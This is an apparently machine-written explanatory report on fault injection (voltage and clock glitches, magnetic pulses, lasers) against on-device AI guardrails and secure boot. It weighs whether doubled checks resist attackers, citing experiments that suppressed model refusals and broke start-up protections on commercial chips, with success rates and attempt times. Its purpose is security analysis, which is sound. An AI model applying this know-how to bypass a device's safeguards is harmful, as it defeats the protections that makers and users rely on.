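# Physical fault injection against safety checks in on-device AI models, and whether doubled checks hold

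## Where the safeguards of an on-device model sit, and what a fault is

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes something wrong. The disturbance may be a magnetic pulse, a laser, or a glitch, which is a very short change in the chip's supply voltage or clock. Engineers use fault injection to test how equipment copes with errors, and attackers use it to get past security. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) dates physical attacks on cryptosystems to the late 1990s.

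Language models now run on phones, laptops and robots, along with their guardrails, meaning any safeguards on a model's inputs or outputs. A person holding such a device can in principle disturb the chip as it runs the check that determines whether an answer reaches the screen. Can such a fault remove a safeguard, and would running the check twice stop an attacker, even one who can cause two faults?

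### The device and its holder

An on-device model runs on the phone, PC, robot or small circuit board itself. When a model runs on a server instead, the user has no physical access to the processor and controls only the text they send over the network. The user of an on-device model can physically reach the processor, memory and power supply, and this same hardware carries out the rules about what the model may say.

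These models are small by server standards but no longer trivial. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), by 2026 flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which comes to about 2 gigabytes. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Apple went further in June 2026 with a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices. All of its weights are stored in flash memory, the device's permanent storage, but only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time.

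Makers put models on the device largely for privacy. Phi Silica, a small language model for Windows PCs, handles every prompt locally, and Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* states that no prompts or outputs go to Microsoft or anyone else during inference (running the model, as opposed to training it). On Android, Google's Gemini Nano model runs inside a system service called AICore. Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation states that AICore has no direct internet access and keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing a request. This privacy benefits the user, but it also means that no second filter on a server sees the exchange, so the local check is the maker's last.

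Some requests leave the device. Android apps can fall back to larger Gemini models in the cloud, and Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation points developers to Apple's servers when a task needs more reasoning or a longer context. The device's holder has no physical access to the safeguards on those servers.

Physical possession matters because it lets an attacker break an assumption that programmers rarely state, that the processor executes the program correctly. In *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, a review of attacks on the software inside devices, Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2018) distinguish three attackers by the level of abstraction at which they operate, and name the assumption each one exploits. An input-output attacker sends malformed input to a program whose author assumed the input would be well formed. A memory attacker runs a malicious program beside the victim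 and reads or changes memory that should be private. A hardware fault attacker makes the processor execute the program incorrectly. Typically, this attacker cannot rewrite the program or alter the inside of the chip, and can only change the chip's operating conditions, send it inputs and observe its outputs.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, are input-output attacks. They are the threat that makers of language models usually discuss. Microsoft's transparency note has an entry for jailbreaks and prompt injection but none for hardware faults. In that entry, Microsoft acknowledges that content filters reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

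### One request, from power-on to screen

On many devices, the first safeguard is secure boot, a start-up process that authenticates each piece of software before running it, usually by verifying a digital signature. All later safeguards depend on this step, since altered software may contain no filter at all. Yuce and colleagues list disabling secure boot among the goals of fault attacks, along with bypassing security checks in general.

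Next the device loads the model's weights from storage into working memory. On Android, AICore manages the model for all apps and keeps it up to date, and downloads pass through a separate open-source component. With Apple's 20-billion-parameter model, the device keeps loading weights while the model is in use. It picks a set of weights to suit each prompt, copies them from flash into working memory, and periodically chooses again as it generates the answer.

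The prompt then goes through an input filter. In Google's diagram of AICore, a request passes through "input safety signals", then the runtime with the model's weights, then "output safety signals". Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe these filters as a final safeguard that evaluates both the prompt and the result before the app receives anything. Apple also filters both input and output. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for developers, the input guardrails cover the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and the model's calls to outside tools, and the output guardrails cover the model's text. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error, and the app's own code has to tell the user.

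The model runs between the filters and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many apps show the tokens as they appear, and Phi Silica supports this. *PGuard* (2026), which proposes a guardrail for models that handle images as well as text, points out that a filter that waits for the end of the answer finds unsafe text only after the model has generated it, so moderation has to happen during generation. Running a separate filtering model repeatedly takes a lot of computation, and PGuard avoids some of it by reading the protected model's internal signals. *PGuard* deals with large models more than with phones, but its point about timing applies to both. In a streaming system, the "output filter" is a series of checks. A fault that defeats one check exposes only the text that check covered, provided the next check works and does not reuse the earlier verdict.

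The last step is to display the output or, for a model that operates a device, to carry out an action. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents a guardrail small enough to run on a phone, which judges each action that a phone-operating agent proposes before the phone carries it out. Existing guardrails of this kind rely on large models in the cloud, so they send every screen, including those showing payments and medical records, to a remote server. The stakes are higher still for robots, because their output is movement. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) gives an embodied robot as its example of a system whose guardrail has to run locally and quickly.

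### The three-line check, and refusal without a branch

Most of these filters end in the same few steps. In simplified form:

```
score = harm_score(answer)
too_harmful = (score > limit)
if too_harmful: block, otherwise: show
```

The first line computes a score, the second compares it with a limit, and the third acts on the result. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a harmful answer scores 0.9. The comparison is true, so the device blocks the answer. This is a coded check, meaning a safeguard written as ordinary program logic.

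Microsoft's filter for Phi Silica works this way, though the shipped code is surely longer. According to Microsoft's *Content moderation* documentation, the filter rates the severity of text in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. At the default setting, "medium", the system returns content of severity 0 to 3, and at "low" only content of severity 0 to 1. (The documentation is inconsistent about level 3, which it also lists as blocked.) Developers can set the limits separately for prompts and responses and for each category, so the filter compares a score with a limit several times in a single exchange.

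On the chip, each of the three lines becomes a few machine instructions, the elementary steps that a processor carries out. The last line contains a branch, an instruction that sends the processor either to the code that blocks the answer or to the code that shows it. If the processor behaves as if the branch were not there, it carries on with whatever code comes next in memory. Whether that code blocks or shows the answer depends on how the programmer and the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions) laid out the program. The answer may have taken billions of operations to write and score, but whether it is shown depends on this one yes-or-no step.

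Learned refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, has no such step. It is stored in the weights. For each token, the model runs the text so far through all its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. Safety training changes the weights so that a harmful request is likely to be followed by a refusal rather than the requested content. No line of the program tests whether the request is harmful, and the model produces a refusal through the same multiplication and addition as any other text. To get past the refusal, a fault would have to change the results of that arithmetic enough, and in the right direction, to make the model comply. This is a different problem from skipping a branch, though not obviously a harder one.

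Shipped systems combine safety training in the model with separate filters. Zhang and Couque say that Google trains safety into Gemini Nano itself, adds safety data when it adapts the model to an app with a LoRA block (a small set of extra weights), and filters the input and output. Apple likewise lists alignment after the main training run and separate "guardrail models" as distinct measures. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a staff member explains that developers can turn the guardrails off in some circumstances, but that the model itself may still refuse to answer.

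A guardrail model combines the two. Its score comes from a neural network, with no branch that stands for "harmful", but the score only has an effect through code like lines two and three. Na's guardrail, LeanGuard, is a compact example. It takes at most 512 tokens as input, runs the network once and outputs a verdict without first generating a chain of reasoning. On Na's tests, it matched a reasoning guardrail built on a much larger model.

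Nearly all published work on guardrails improves line one. On 110 tasks from a benchmark of attacks on phone agents, Zhang and colleagues' phone guardrail cut fully successful attacks from 13 to 3, while completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. Apple reports in *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) that it adjusted its guardrails to reduce false positives, harmless texts that the filter blocks by mistake. These changes improve judgement on a chip that works, but even a perfect classifier would not help if the device computed the right score and then took the wrong branch.

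Apple's 2025 talk compares the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. This argument is sound for badly worded prompts and ordinary classifier errors, because a prompt that fools one layer will often fail against another. It is weaker for faults, because all the layers run on one device, often from one power supply, and the person holding the device can try as often as they like.

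### Faults and fault models

In this field, a fault is an error in the hardware's behaviour, whatever its cause. Most faults are accidental. *ZOFI* (2019), which presents a tool for testing software against such errors, lists alpha particles striking the silicon and fluctuations in the power supply among the natural causes, and describes these events as fairly frequent in large data centres because they have so many machines. An attacker causes the same kind of fault deliberately and chooses when to do so. A dip in voltage can lead to a wrong instruction by disrupting the circuit's timing.

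Most programs have no special defence against faults, but a fault often doesn't help an attacker. Tools like ZOFI sort the outcomes of injected errors into five groups: the protective software detects the error, the program's data comes out wrong, the program runs forever, the program stops with an exception, or nothing changes. If a fault crashes the three-line check, the crash is a nuisance, but it doesn't release the blocked output. The fault is harmful only in the narrow case where the device keeps running normally and shows what it should have blocked.

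To reason about defences, engineers need a fault model, which is a statement of the errors they assume an attacker can cause. One fault model is that the attacker can skip one instruction. Another is that the attacker can change any one bit in a register, a tiny store inside the processor for the value in use. Any claim that a defence works depends on the fault model, so a program can be provably safe against one skipped instruction but fail when a single value is altered.

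The most common fault model in work on small processors is the instruction skip, in which the processor behaves as if one instruction were missing. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* treats it as a realistic threat, citing experiments that produced it on different processor architectures and with different injection methods. The experiments concern microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers found in appliances and sensors. A phone's main processor is far more complicated, and a neural accelerator, which does much of a model's arithmetic, differs from both.

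Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault affects one computation and leaves stored data intact, while a persistent fault is an error in stored data that lasts until the device reloads the data or restarts. In the three-line check, a transient fault in the comparison lets through one answer. A persistent error in the stored limit, such as 0.5 becoming 500, lets through every answer until the limit is reloaded. How long an error in the model's weights lasts depends on the design. In Apple's large on-device model, for example, an error in a working copy of the weights disappears when the device replaces that copy from flash.

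Papers do not always use these words the same way. *ARMORY* (2021), a fault simulator for programs on a family of ARM microcontrollers, calls an instruction fault "permanent" if it affects the instruction every time it runs, as an error in program memory would, and "transient" if it affects a single execution. For registers, it adds a middle case, an error that lasts until the program overwrites the value.

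### One fault or several

The natural defence against a fault that strikes once is temporal redundancy, which means running the same computation or check more than once, in sequence, and comparing the results. In the running example, the device scores the answer and compares the score with the limit, then repeats both steps, and shows the answer only if it passes both times. Skipping one branch is then not enough to bypass the check, because the other round still blocks the answer.

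That reasoning assumes a single-fault attacker, who can cause only one fault per run of the program. A multi-fault attacker can cause two or more coordinated faults in the same run and could, in principle, defeat each round of the check in turn. The value of doubling the check depends on how much harder the second fault is to cause than the first.

A single fault can defeat both copies of a doubled check, which is called a common-cause fault. If the device computes the score once and compares it twice, a fault that corrupts the score can defeat both comparisons. So can a fault that corrupts the limit, if both comparisons read it from the same place in memory.

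Researchers have studied temporal redundancy mostly as a protection for cryptography and embedded programs, and have disagreed about whether to repeat whole functions, as in the doubled check above, or individual machine instructions. In *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks*, Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014) tested two instruction-level schemes with electromagnetic pulses on a 32-bit microcontroller. To their knowledge, this was the first published experiment on the security of such schemes, and they reported both benefits and limitations. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* also favours repeating instructions. It argues that if a whole function is repeated, an attacker can repeat the fault too, and that this is practical even with common, low-cost equipment.

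## How disturbances of a chip become wrong instructions

Whether an attacker can repeat a fault, and so get past a repeated check, depends on how a disturbance in a chip's wires affects the running program. The attacker can disturb some of the processor's transistors for a few billionths of a second and observe the result, but cannot directly make the processor skip a branch. Most measurements of these effects come from microcontrollers and purpose-built test chips.

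### The timing rule

A processor works in steps, paced by a clock signal that ticks millions or billions of times a second. Between two ticks, signals run through a chain of logic gates from one set of flip-flops (storage cells that hold one bit each) to the next. At the tick, the receiving flip-flops copy whatever is on their input wires. They copy the right values only if the signals have arrived and settled by then. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introduction to fault attacks, give the condition, which in plain words is:

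```
clock period > output delay + longest path delay + setup time - skew
```

The output delay is the time a flip-flop takes to put its stored bit on the wire, and the setup time is how long the incoming signal must hold steady before the tick. Skew is the small difference between the times the tick reaches the two flip-flops.

In an invented example, a chip's clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, with an output delay of 1 nanosecond, a longest path delay of 7, a setup time of 1 and no skew. These times add up to 9 nanoseconds, leaving a margin, called slack, of 1 nanosecond. If an attacker shortens a single cycle to 8 nanoseconds, the slowest signal arrives too late, and its flip-flop may copy the old value instead of the new one. If that signal carried the verdict on an answer with a harm score of 0.9 against a limit of 0.5, the device could record the answer as acceptable. Signals on shorter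 paths still arrive in time, so the rest of the chip may keep working normally.

Lowering the voltage breaks the same rule from the other side, by lengthening the path delay. A gate changes its output by moving a tiny amount of electric charge. At a lower voltage its transistors pass less current, so the change takes longer. For one simple gate, the textbook formula that Liu and colleagues reproduce comes down to:

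```
gate delay is proportional to [ 2T/(V - T) + ln(3 - 4T/V) ] / (V - T)
```

V is the supply voltage and T is the threshold voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct. With V at 1 volt and T at 0.3, the expression comes to 2.06. With V at 0.8, it comes to 3.21, so a 20% drop in supply voltage makes the gate 56% slower. The 7-nanosecond path now takes almost 11 nanoseconds, which is longer than the clock period.

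Shanmugam, Liu and Schaumont (2025), in *CAPRI6*, tested the rule on a purpose-built chip. It has six copies of one microcontroller core and a scan chain, a built-in path for reading out the stored bits after a single clock cycle. They ran an instruction that copies a 16-bit value, shortened the cycle by different amounts and counted how many bits were wrong. At the shortest cycle every core got three or four bits wrong, and at the longest none did. The bits that failed were mainly those with the least slack in the chip's design data. The cores had the same logic but failed differently because the design software had laid out their wires differently. One core was the most sensitive when copying, and another when multiplying.

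Liu and colleagues treat clock and voltage glitches as one technique because experiments they review found that the two cause identical faults. In *Future Result Capture*, Boulifa, Chehab and colleagues (2026) got the same unusual fault from both on a commercial microcontroller, but the voltage glitches caused faults more often and also caused other kinds of error.

A voltage glitch can affect some parts of a chip more than others, although textbook accounts treat it as uniform because every gate draws on the same supply. In *GlitchSnipe*, Khojasteh Dana, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2026) used sensors spread across FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can rearrange, to measure how a disturbance travels through the power wiring. Its different frequency components reached different regions, and the researchers caused localised faults in simple control circuits and in an encryption circuit.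 Small changes in a circuit's position on the chip made it more or less vulnerable, so a defender can't assume that a circuit which survived testing in one layout will survive in another. How far the result carries over to a phone's processor, whose layout is fixed at the factory, is an open question.

### Magnetic pulses and laser light

An attacker can disturb a chip with a magnetic pulse, without connecting a wire to it. A surge of current through a small coil held just above the chip abruptly changes the magnetic field, and this change drives a current around any closed loop of metal nearby, as in a wireless charger. Chips contain many such loops. The test chip in *Hierarchical EMFI Analysis on a RISC-V SoC*, by Shanmugam, Liu and colleagues, has about 4.5 metres of supply wiring in a core roughly 2 millimetres square. In their model, which they describe as a first approximation, a strong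 pulse can briefly lower the 1.8-volt supply by more than 1.4 volts at a given spot.

A magnetic pulse can cause a local drop in voltage, which slows the gates around it and can break the timing rule just as a glitch does. The pulse can also upset a flip-flop directly. Researchers have argued over which explanation is right, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which both effects occurred in the same attack. In Shanmugam and colleagues' experiments, the signals had already settled when the pulse came, so late arrival can't fully explain those faults.

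Laser light acts directly on the silicon. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) explains that a photon with enough energy frees an electron and leaves a "hole", a gap that behaves like a positive charge. Where two types of silicon meet inside a transistor, an electric field pulls the electron and the hole in opposite directions, creating a brief current. While the current flows, a transistor that should be off can behave as if it were on, and a stored 1 may become a 0. Infrared light passes through the bulk of the silicon, so an attacker can work from the back of the chip, where no metal layers block the light.

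### Precision, access and cost

The table combines precision ratings from Yuce and colleagues with price ranges from Liu and colleagues.

| Technique | Where it acts | Control over timing | Access needed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Whole chip | High | An external clock line | $50 to $600 |
| Voltage glitch | Whole chip, though unevenly | High | The chip's supply line | $50 to $600 |
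| Magnetic pulse | A region, to about a millimetre | High | A coil close to the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
| Laser | A spot, to about a micrometre | High | Bare silicon, with the chip's package open | $500 to over $50,000 |

Clock glitching is the easiest of the four to rule out because it fails on any device that generates its clock inside the chip. The rating for timing control in voltage attacks is debatable because Yuce and colleagues score it as high in their table but write elsewhere that the attacker lacks precise control over timing.

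*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) classes the first three techniques as non-invasive and the laser as semi-invasive or invasive. "Non-invasive" refers only to the chip, so the holder of a phone would still have to open the case and reach the circuit board. To use a laser, they would also have to open the chip's package, which can ruin the chip, and they may have only one phone.

Estimates of equipment cost vary widely. Liu and colleagues' main cost table starts magnetic equipment at $4,000, but their appendix lists a $10 magnetic method that can make some small processors skip an instruction. The range is wider for lasers. The first published attack used a second-hand camera flash for $30 and a laser pointer for $8, and caused random faults. Plin's setup cost about $250,000. The extra money mostly buys control over which bits change, so an attacker who needs only some fault at roughly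 the right moment can spend very little.

### From a wrong bit to a wrong program

A disturbance does lasting harm only if a flip-flop or memory cell captures it. The effect then depends on how the processor was using the captured bit. Processors handle instructions in a pipeline, with several instructions at different stages at once. For each instruction, the processor fetches it from memory, decodes it, reads its inputs, executes it and stores the result.

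Yuce and colleagues worked out what a single wrong bit would do at each stage of a generic pipeline. During fetching or decoding, it changes the instruction itself, so the processor may carry out a different operation, use the wrong location for its inputs or result, or fetch the next instruction from the wrong address. During execution, the effect depends on the type of instruction. A simple logical operation gives a result with one wrong bit. A load from memory may use the wrong address, which can make any number of bits in the result wrong. A comparison can give the wrong result, and a branch can go the wrong way.

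An error in the score, the limit, the comparison or the branch can therefore make the three-line check fail, so that the device releases a harmful answer. These failures look the same from the outside. An error in a memory cell lasts until the program next writes to that cell, which may be hours later for a value set once at start-up.

Shanmugam and colleagues traced one error from a flipped bit to a wrong program result. They could read all 12,756 flip-flops on their chip after every clock cycle, and the program was a PIN check, a common test case in this field. A magnetic pulse flipped one bit in a register. A few cycles later the program stored that register's contents, and the bad value overwrote an instruction in memory. The altered instruction stayed there, so the transient fault became a persistent one. When the processor fetched that instruction, it put a wrong value into another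 register and then got one step out of sequence, so it missed a branch. The program finished normally and accepted a wrong PIN without any error signal.

Nobody can reason about every flip-flop in every cycle of a real program, so engineers choose a level at which to model faults. A bit-level fault sets a bit to 1, resets it to 0 or flips it. An instruction-level fault skips or changes an instruction. A program-level fault reverses a branch or corrupts a variable. According to Boulifa and colleagues, models close to the program are easier to use than models close to the hardware, which are more accurate but take a lot of computation to simulate.

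Liu and colleagues reviewed tools that search programs for weak points and found that most of them mark far too much code. In some results nearly every line counted as vulnerable, so a programmer could not use them to decide where to put a defence. Their remedy is to exclude faults that the hardware makes implausible. For example, if a program represents "pass" and "fail" by two numbers that differ in all eight bits, they judge that a fault will not turn one into the other.

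In *Glitching Demystified* (2021), Spensky, Machiry and colleagues disturbed a microcontroller while it compared two 32-bit numbers that differed in many bits. In two of the successful attempts, the register under test held exactly the number it needed to match. No plausible set of bit flips would produce that result, so the researchers concluded that the processor had loaded the correct number, which the program kept for the comparison, into the wrong register. Numbers that differ in many bits are unlikely to match by chance, but they offer little protection when the correct number is already on the chip and a fault can load it into the wrong register.

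### What "one skipped instruction" leaves out

"Instruction skip" is a fairly good description of how a program appears to behave after a fault, but a poor description of what the chip did. Spensky and colleagues simulated every possible one-directional change to the branch instructions of a common ARM instruction set. Changing 1s to 0s made the program behave as if the branch were missing more than 60% of the time, while changing 0s to 1s did so less than 30% of the time. In both cases, when the branch seemed to be missing, the processor had executed a different instruction that did not branch.

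Their tests on a physical chip add to the uncertainty. The program ran in a loop that it should never have left, and a glitch counted as successful if the program exited. In many of the successes, the register for the compared value held a wrong value, so some of the branch instructions may have executed correctly on bad data. This matters for a doubled check because bad data that both branches read is a common-cause fault.

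Timing makes the model even less accurate, because a pipeline holds several instructions at once and a fault in a single clock cycle can affect more than one of them. *Analyzing the Fault Injection Sensitivity of Secure Embedded Software*, by Yuce, Farhady Ghalaty and colleagues, pointed this out in 2017. Boulifa and colleagues have since shown the effect on a commercial chip, a small microcontroller with the open RISC-V instruction set. In their experiments, one instruction stored the result of the instruction after it. The processor then skipped that next instruction, executed the third correctly, and skipped or corrupted the next four. A single glitch affected up to seven instructions in a row, which matches the number that this chip can hold in progress at once. The effects sometimes extended further when the sequence included a slow operation such as division.

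The effect was repeatable. The experiments included 96,000 clock-glitch injections, with 20 repeats at every setting, and a second chip of the same type behaved the same way. In the paper's analysis of a password check, the fault would make the program compare the correct password with itself. Every comparison would then succeed, even though the comparison and branch instructions still ran correctly. If a defence simply repeats an instruction straight after the original, the same glitch could also affect the second copy.

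### How often faults succeed

Most disturbances do not help an attacker. In Shanmugam and colleagues' PIN experiments, 209 of 331 magnetic pulses had no effect on the outcome, 63 crashed the program, 54 reset the chip, and two made the program accept a wrong PIN. The remaining three runs could not be classified.

Both successes came from the 191 pulses aimed at a plain version of the check. None of the 140 pulses aimed at a hardened version succeeded, but this is weak evidence that the hardening works. If both versions were equally vulnerable, with a success rate of about 1%, all 140 pulses would still fail more than a fifth of the time.

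The results are lopsided partly because a wrong bit does no harm if the program overwrites it before reading it, or if it sits in a part of the chip that the program isn't using. A wrong bit in an address can stop the program by sending the processor to memory that doesn't exist or to bytes that aren't valid instructions. In 29 of the 65 crashes and successes, the first error appeared in the unit that fetches instructions. That unit works on every cycle and determines what the processor does next, so a small error there quickly causes more. The number of wrong bits also rises with the intensity of the disturbance, according to Yuce and colleagues. Below a threshold there are none, and well above it there may be too many for the program to keep running.

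To measure the upper limit of what an attacker can do, Spensky and colleagues controlled the microcontroller's clock directly and used a perfect signal for when to inject each glitch. They tried the full range of glitch settings against three unprotected loops, and between 0.347% and 0.705% of attempts succeeded, depending on the loop. They then searched automatically for the best setting, and the faster of two searches took less than 16 minutes to find one that worked in 10 attempts out of 10. Ten successes in a row are still compatible with a true rate of about 75%, but even that is far above the rates across all settings. An attacker's success rate therefore depends heavily on whether they have already found a good setting. These results come from laboratory conditions that few real targets would offer.

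A success rate alone is therefore not very informative. Liu and colleagues list 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for magnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. Each figure comes from a separate experiment on a different target, so the figures are a poor guide to how the techniques compare on any one device.

More recent work suggests that the effects of magnetic pulses are hard to reproduce. *EMMap* (2025) reports that fault injection with these pulses still depends on trial and error and often lacks precision and repeatability. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which tested a plug-in accelerator for neural networks, shows one reason. Close to the point where faults begin, tiny differences in the coil's height or the pulse's strength changed the outcome from one trial to the next. A larger coil disturbed several parts of the chip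 at once. Effective voltage glitches are also hard to find, and *GlitchLab* (2026) treats finding one as a search through many combinations of settings.

None of this protects a device whose owner can keep trying. Liu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by the average time until it succeeds. A method that works 1% of the time and allows ten attempts a minute takes ten minutes on average, while one that works 0.1% of the time and allows a thousand attempts a minute takes one minute. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which an attack copies small decision-tree models by causing faults in them. The attack needed 703 extra runs because its voltage glitches were imprecise, yet the chip's total computing time was about half a millisecond. Resetting and controlling the equipment takes longer. According to Spensky and colleagues, even the game console attacks sold as products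 worked only some of the time and retried automatically.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for an on-device language model. At a success rate of 0.347%, an attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success after about 860 independent attempts. One of Spensky and colleagues' searches ran at about ten attempts a second, which would complete 860 attempts in under a minute and a half. Attempts on a language model would be slower. If each one meant restarting the device, loading the weights and generating the answer again, and took 30 seconds, 860 attempts would take about seven hours. That would be tedious but practical for someone who owns the device. The success rate is the least certain part of this estimate, because it comes from a bare microcontroller with an ideal trigger and could be very different on a phone.

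## When the holder of a device needs a fault at all

Phone owners can often get the same answer without spending seven hours injecting faults, and few would inject faults when an easier method works. Some makers publish their models' weights. With such an open-weight model, the owner can use another computer to run a copy altered so that it no longer refuses. If the device is unlocked, meaning that it accepts software its maker has not approved, the owner can change or remove the filters. A jailbreak prompt is easier still, since the owner only has to type it.

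In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used magnetic pulses to suppress refusals on two NVIDIA boards of a type common in robots. They acknowledge that anyone with open weights can run a copy with refusals removed on their own hardware, and that simpler attacks exist on a device whose software isn't locked. They also exclude jailbreak prompts, so their results don't show whether a fault is easier or harder to use than a well-worded prompt on the same model.

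They reply that faults matter when the model is bound to the device, either because its weights are secret and never leave the device or because the model controls what the device does.

### Secret weights and moving machines

The argument from physical control is more convincing. To make a warehouse robot arm do something its model would refuse, an attacker needs access to the computer that drives it, because altering a copy of the model on a laptop does not affect the arm. If that computer is locked, there are few ways to get in.

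Keeping a model's weights secret matters less if the attacker only wants forbidden text, because an open model of similar ability could supply it. Secret weights give an attacker a reason to use faults only if the secret model can do something that open models can't.

The experiments also fit this reply only partly. Horvath and colleagues used open-weight models because researchers can analyse refusal in them and compare physical faults with simulated ones. An attacker can likewise practise on a copy of an open model. If the weights were secret, the attacker would have to find working faults by trial and error on the device, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also used developer kits in place of locked products. They showed that a fault can suppress refusal, but it is still unknown how hard this would be on a locked device with a secret model, where an attacker would have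 the most reason to try.

They also assume that no separate filter checks the model's inputs or outputs. They argue that such filters can need more resources than small devices have, and would run on the same hardware, where an attacker could fault them too. The second point is plausible, but they did not test it. Google's and Apple's phone systems do have separate filters.

### Owners, thieves and visitors

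People with physical access to a device can be in very different positions. An owner has unlimited time, can restart the device after every failure and can buy a second one to practise on. The owner usually wants an answer or an action that the maker has forbidden, and only needs the fault to work once.

A thief also has time but lacks the passcode, and probably cares more about the data on the phone than about the model's refusals. Most published work on phones is about this kind of attacker.

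A visitor, such as a technician or a guest, may have only minutes with a device that someone else will keep using. A transient fault is of little use to the visitor unless it causes harm during the visit, as it could with a robot. A persistent fault in the model's weights could outlast the visit. Horvath and colleagues include such third parties in their threat model, but their attacker has to remove the device's heatsink or enclosure and cool the chip by other means, which would be hard to do unnoticed in a short visit.

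The concern that faults could defeat doubled guardrails therefore applies mainly to owners of locked devices and to people who can take a device away and work on it in private. Both can make many attempts, so a defence that only lowers the success rate of each attempt must lower it a lot.

### Why every guardrail depends on start-up

A locked device stays locked because of secure boot. The processor first runs the boot ROM, read-only code built into the silicon at the factory. That code verifies the signature of the next program, which verifies the one after it, and so on until the operating system is running. The code for an output filter and the code that loads the model's weights both come near the end of this sequence, called a chain of trust.

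Repeating the three-line harm check does not help if start-up authentication fails, because altered software can leave out every copy. It can also load a different model, so training the original model to refuse does not help either.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fault defeats one round of the harm check in 1 attempt out of 100, and that the two rounds fail independently. Defeating both then takes 10,000 attempts on average. But if a fault also defeats start-up authentication in 1 attempt out of 100, an attacker who can write replacement software can bypass the harm check entirely and succeed after 100 attempts on average. The second round adds no protection against such an attacker.

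Flaws in the boot ROM are unusually serious because the maker cannot fix them with an update, so every device already sold keeps them. The boot ROM also runs with the highest privileges, before later software sets up its protections. However, it authenticates the next program at every start, so a fault that bypasses this check normally has to succeed again after a restart.

Secure boot also helps keep weights secret, because a program with full control of a device can usually read what the device stores. An attacker who reads the weights can alter a copy of the model and run it elsewhere.

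Horvath and colleagues assume that secure boot holds. They note that faults have defeated it on other platforms and treat those attacks as a separate matter. That assumption is reasonable for a study of learned refusal, but a manufacturer can't ignore those attacks.

### Three chips whose start-up failed

Researchers have broken the start-up protections of several commercial chips with faults. None of the three cases below involved an AI model.

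*There's A Hole In Your SoC* (2020), by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes an attack on an older tablet with a MediaTek MT8163V, a 64-bit processor far more complex than a microcontroller. The researchers used voltage glitches to make the boot ROM accept a program that should have failed its signature check, and then ran their own code. About 15% to 20% of glitch attempts succeeded. The equipment cost less than $400, and an intern did the work with one adviser. NCC Group suspected that other MediaTek chips had the same weakness but did not test them.

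The ESP32 V3, a cheap wireless chip found in many household gadgets, is a harder test because its maker, Espressif, strengthened it after researchers broke earlier versions with faults in 2019 and 2020. Its boot ROM contains many redundancies, such as reading some security settings several times. In *Breaking Espressif's ESP32 V3*, Delvaux, Mune and colleagues (2024) bypassed both its secure boot and the encryption of its stored software with a single magnetic pulse, succeeding in about 2% of attempts.

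According to Delvaux and colleagues, a team from Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, had earlier tried magnetic pulses on the same chip. That team found it infeasible to corrupt several reads with several pulses, probably because of the redundancies, and extracted the encryption key by other methods. Delvaux and colleagues say their own attack worked mainly because it needed only one pulse, which diverted the processor shortly before it verified the signature. The repetition seems to have stopped an attacker who had to fault every copy, but it did not protect against a fault that diverted the processor.

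Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a modern chip used in many Android phones. The chip is made on a 4-nanometre process, much finer than that of the chips in most fault experiments. Ledger's researchers used magnetic pulses during start-up to gain full control of the processor at its highest privilege level. They made about one attempt per second and report that 0.1% to 1% of attempts succeeded. They bypassed a security check in the boot ROM other than the signature check, so doubling only the signature check would not have stopped them.

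If attempts are independent, the average wait on the Dimensity 7300 is 100 seconds at a success rate of 1% and 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, at 0.1%. Individual waits vary widely, so the table also gives the wait needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| Case | Success per attempt | Attempts per second | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCC Group, MediaTek MT8163V | 15% to 20% | Not stated | 5 to 7 attempts | 14 to 19 attempts |
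| Delvaux and colleagues, ESP32 V3 | About 2% | 3.4 | 15 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Ledger, MediaTek Dimensity 7300 | 0.1% to 1% | About 1 | 100 to 1,000 seconds | 5 to 50 minutes |

Ledger describes the wait as "a few minutes", which fits the upper part of its range better than the lower.

All these times exclude the work of developing a method. NCC Group needed several days of automated searching to reach its best rates. Ledger's researchers started in February 2025 and first ran their own code in early May. Repeating that work would take months. Someone given a finished method and suitable equipment would need perhaps an afternoon, most of it spent opening the phone.

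In March 2026, Ledger disclosed another weakness in MediaTek chips, which is easy to confuse with this one because both affect the Dimensity 7300. MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) attributes it to a logic error in the preloader, the program that the boot ROM starts, so exploiting it needs no injected fault. According to Android Authority, MediaTek sent fixes to phone makers on 5 January 2026. The boot ROM itself cannot be patched in phones already sold.

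### What manufacturers leave out of scope

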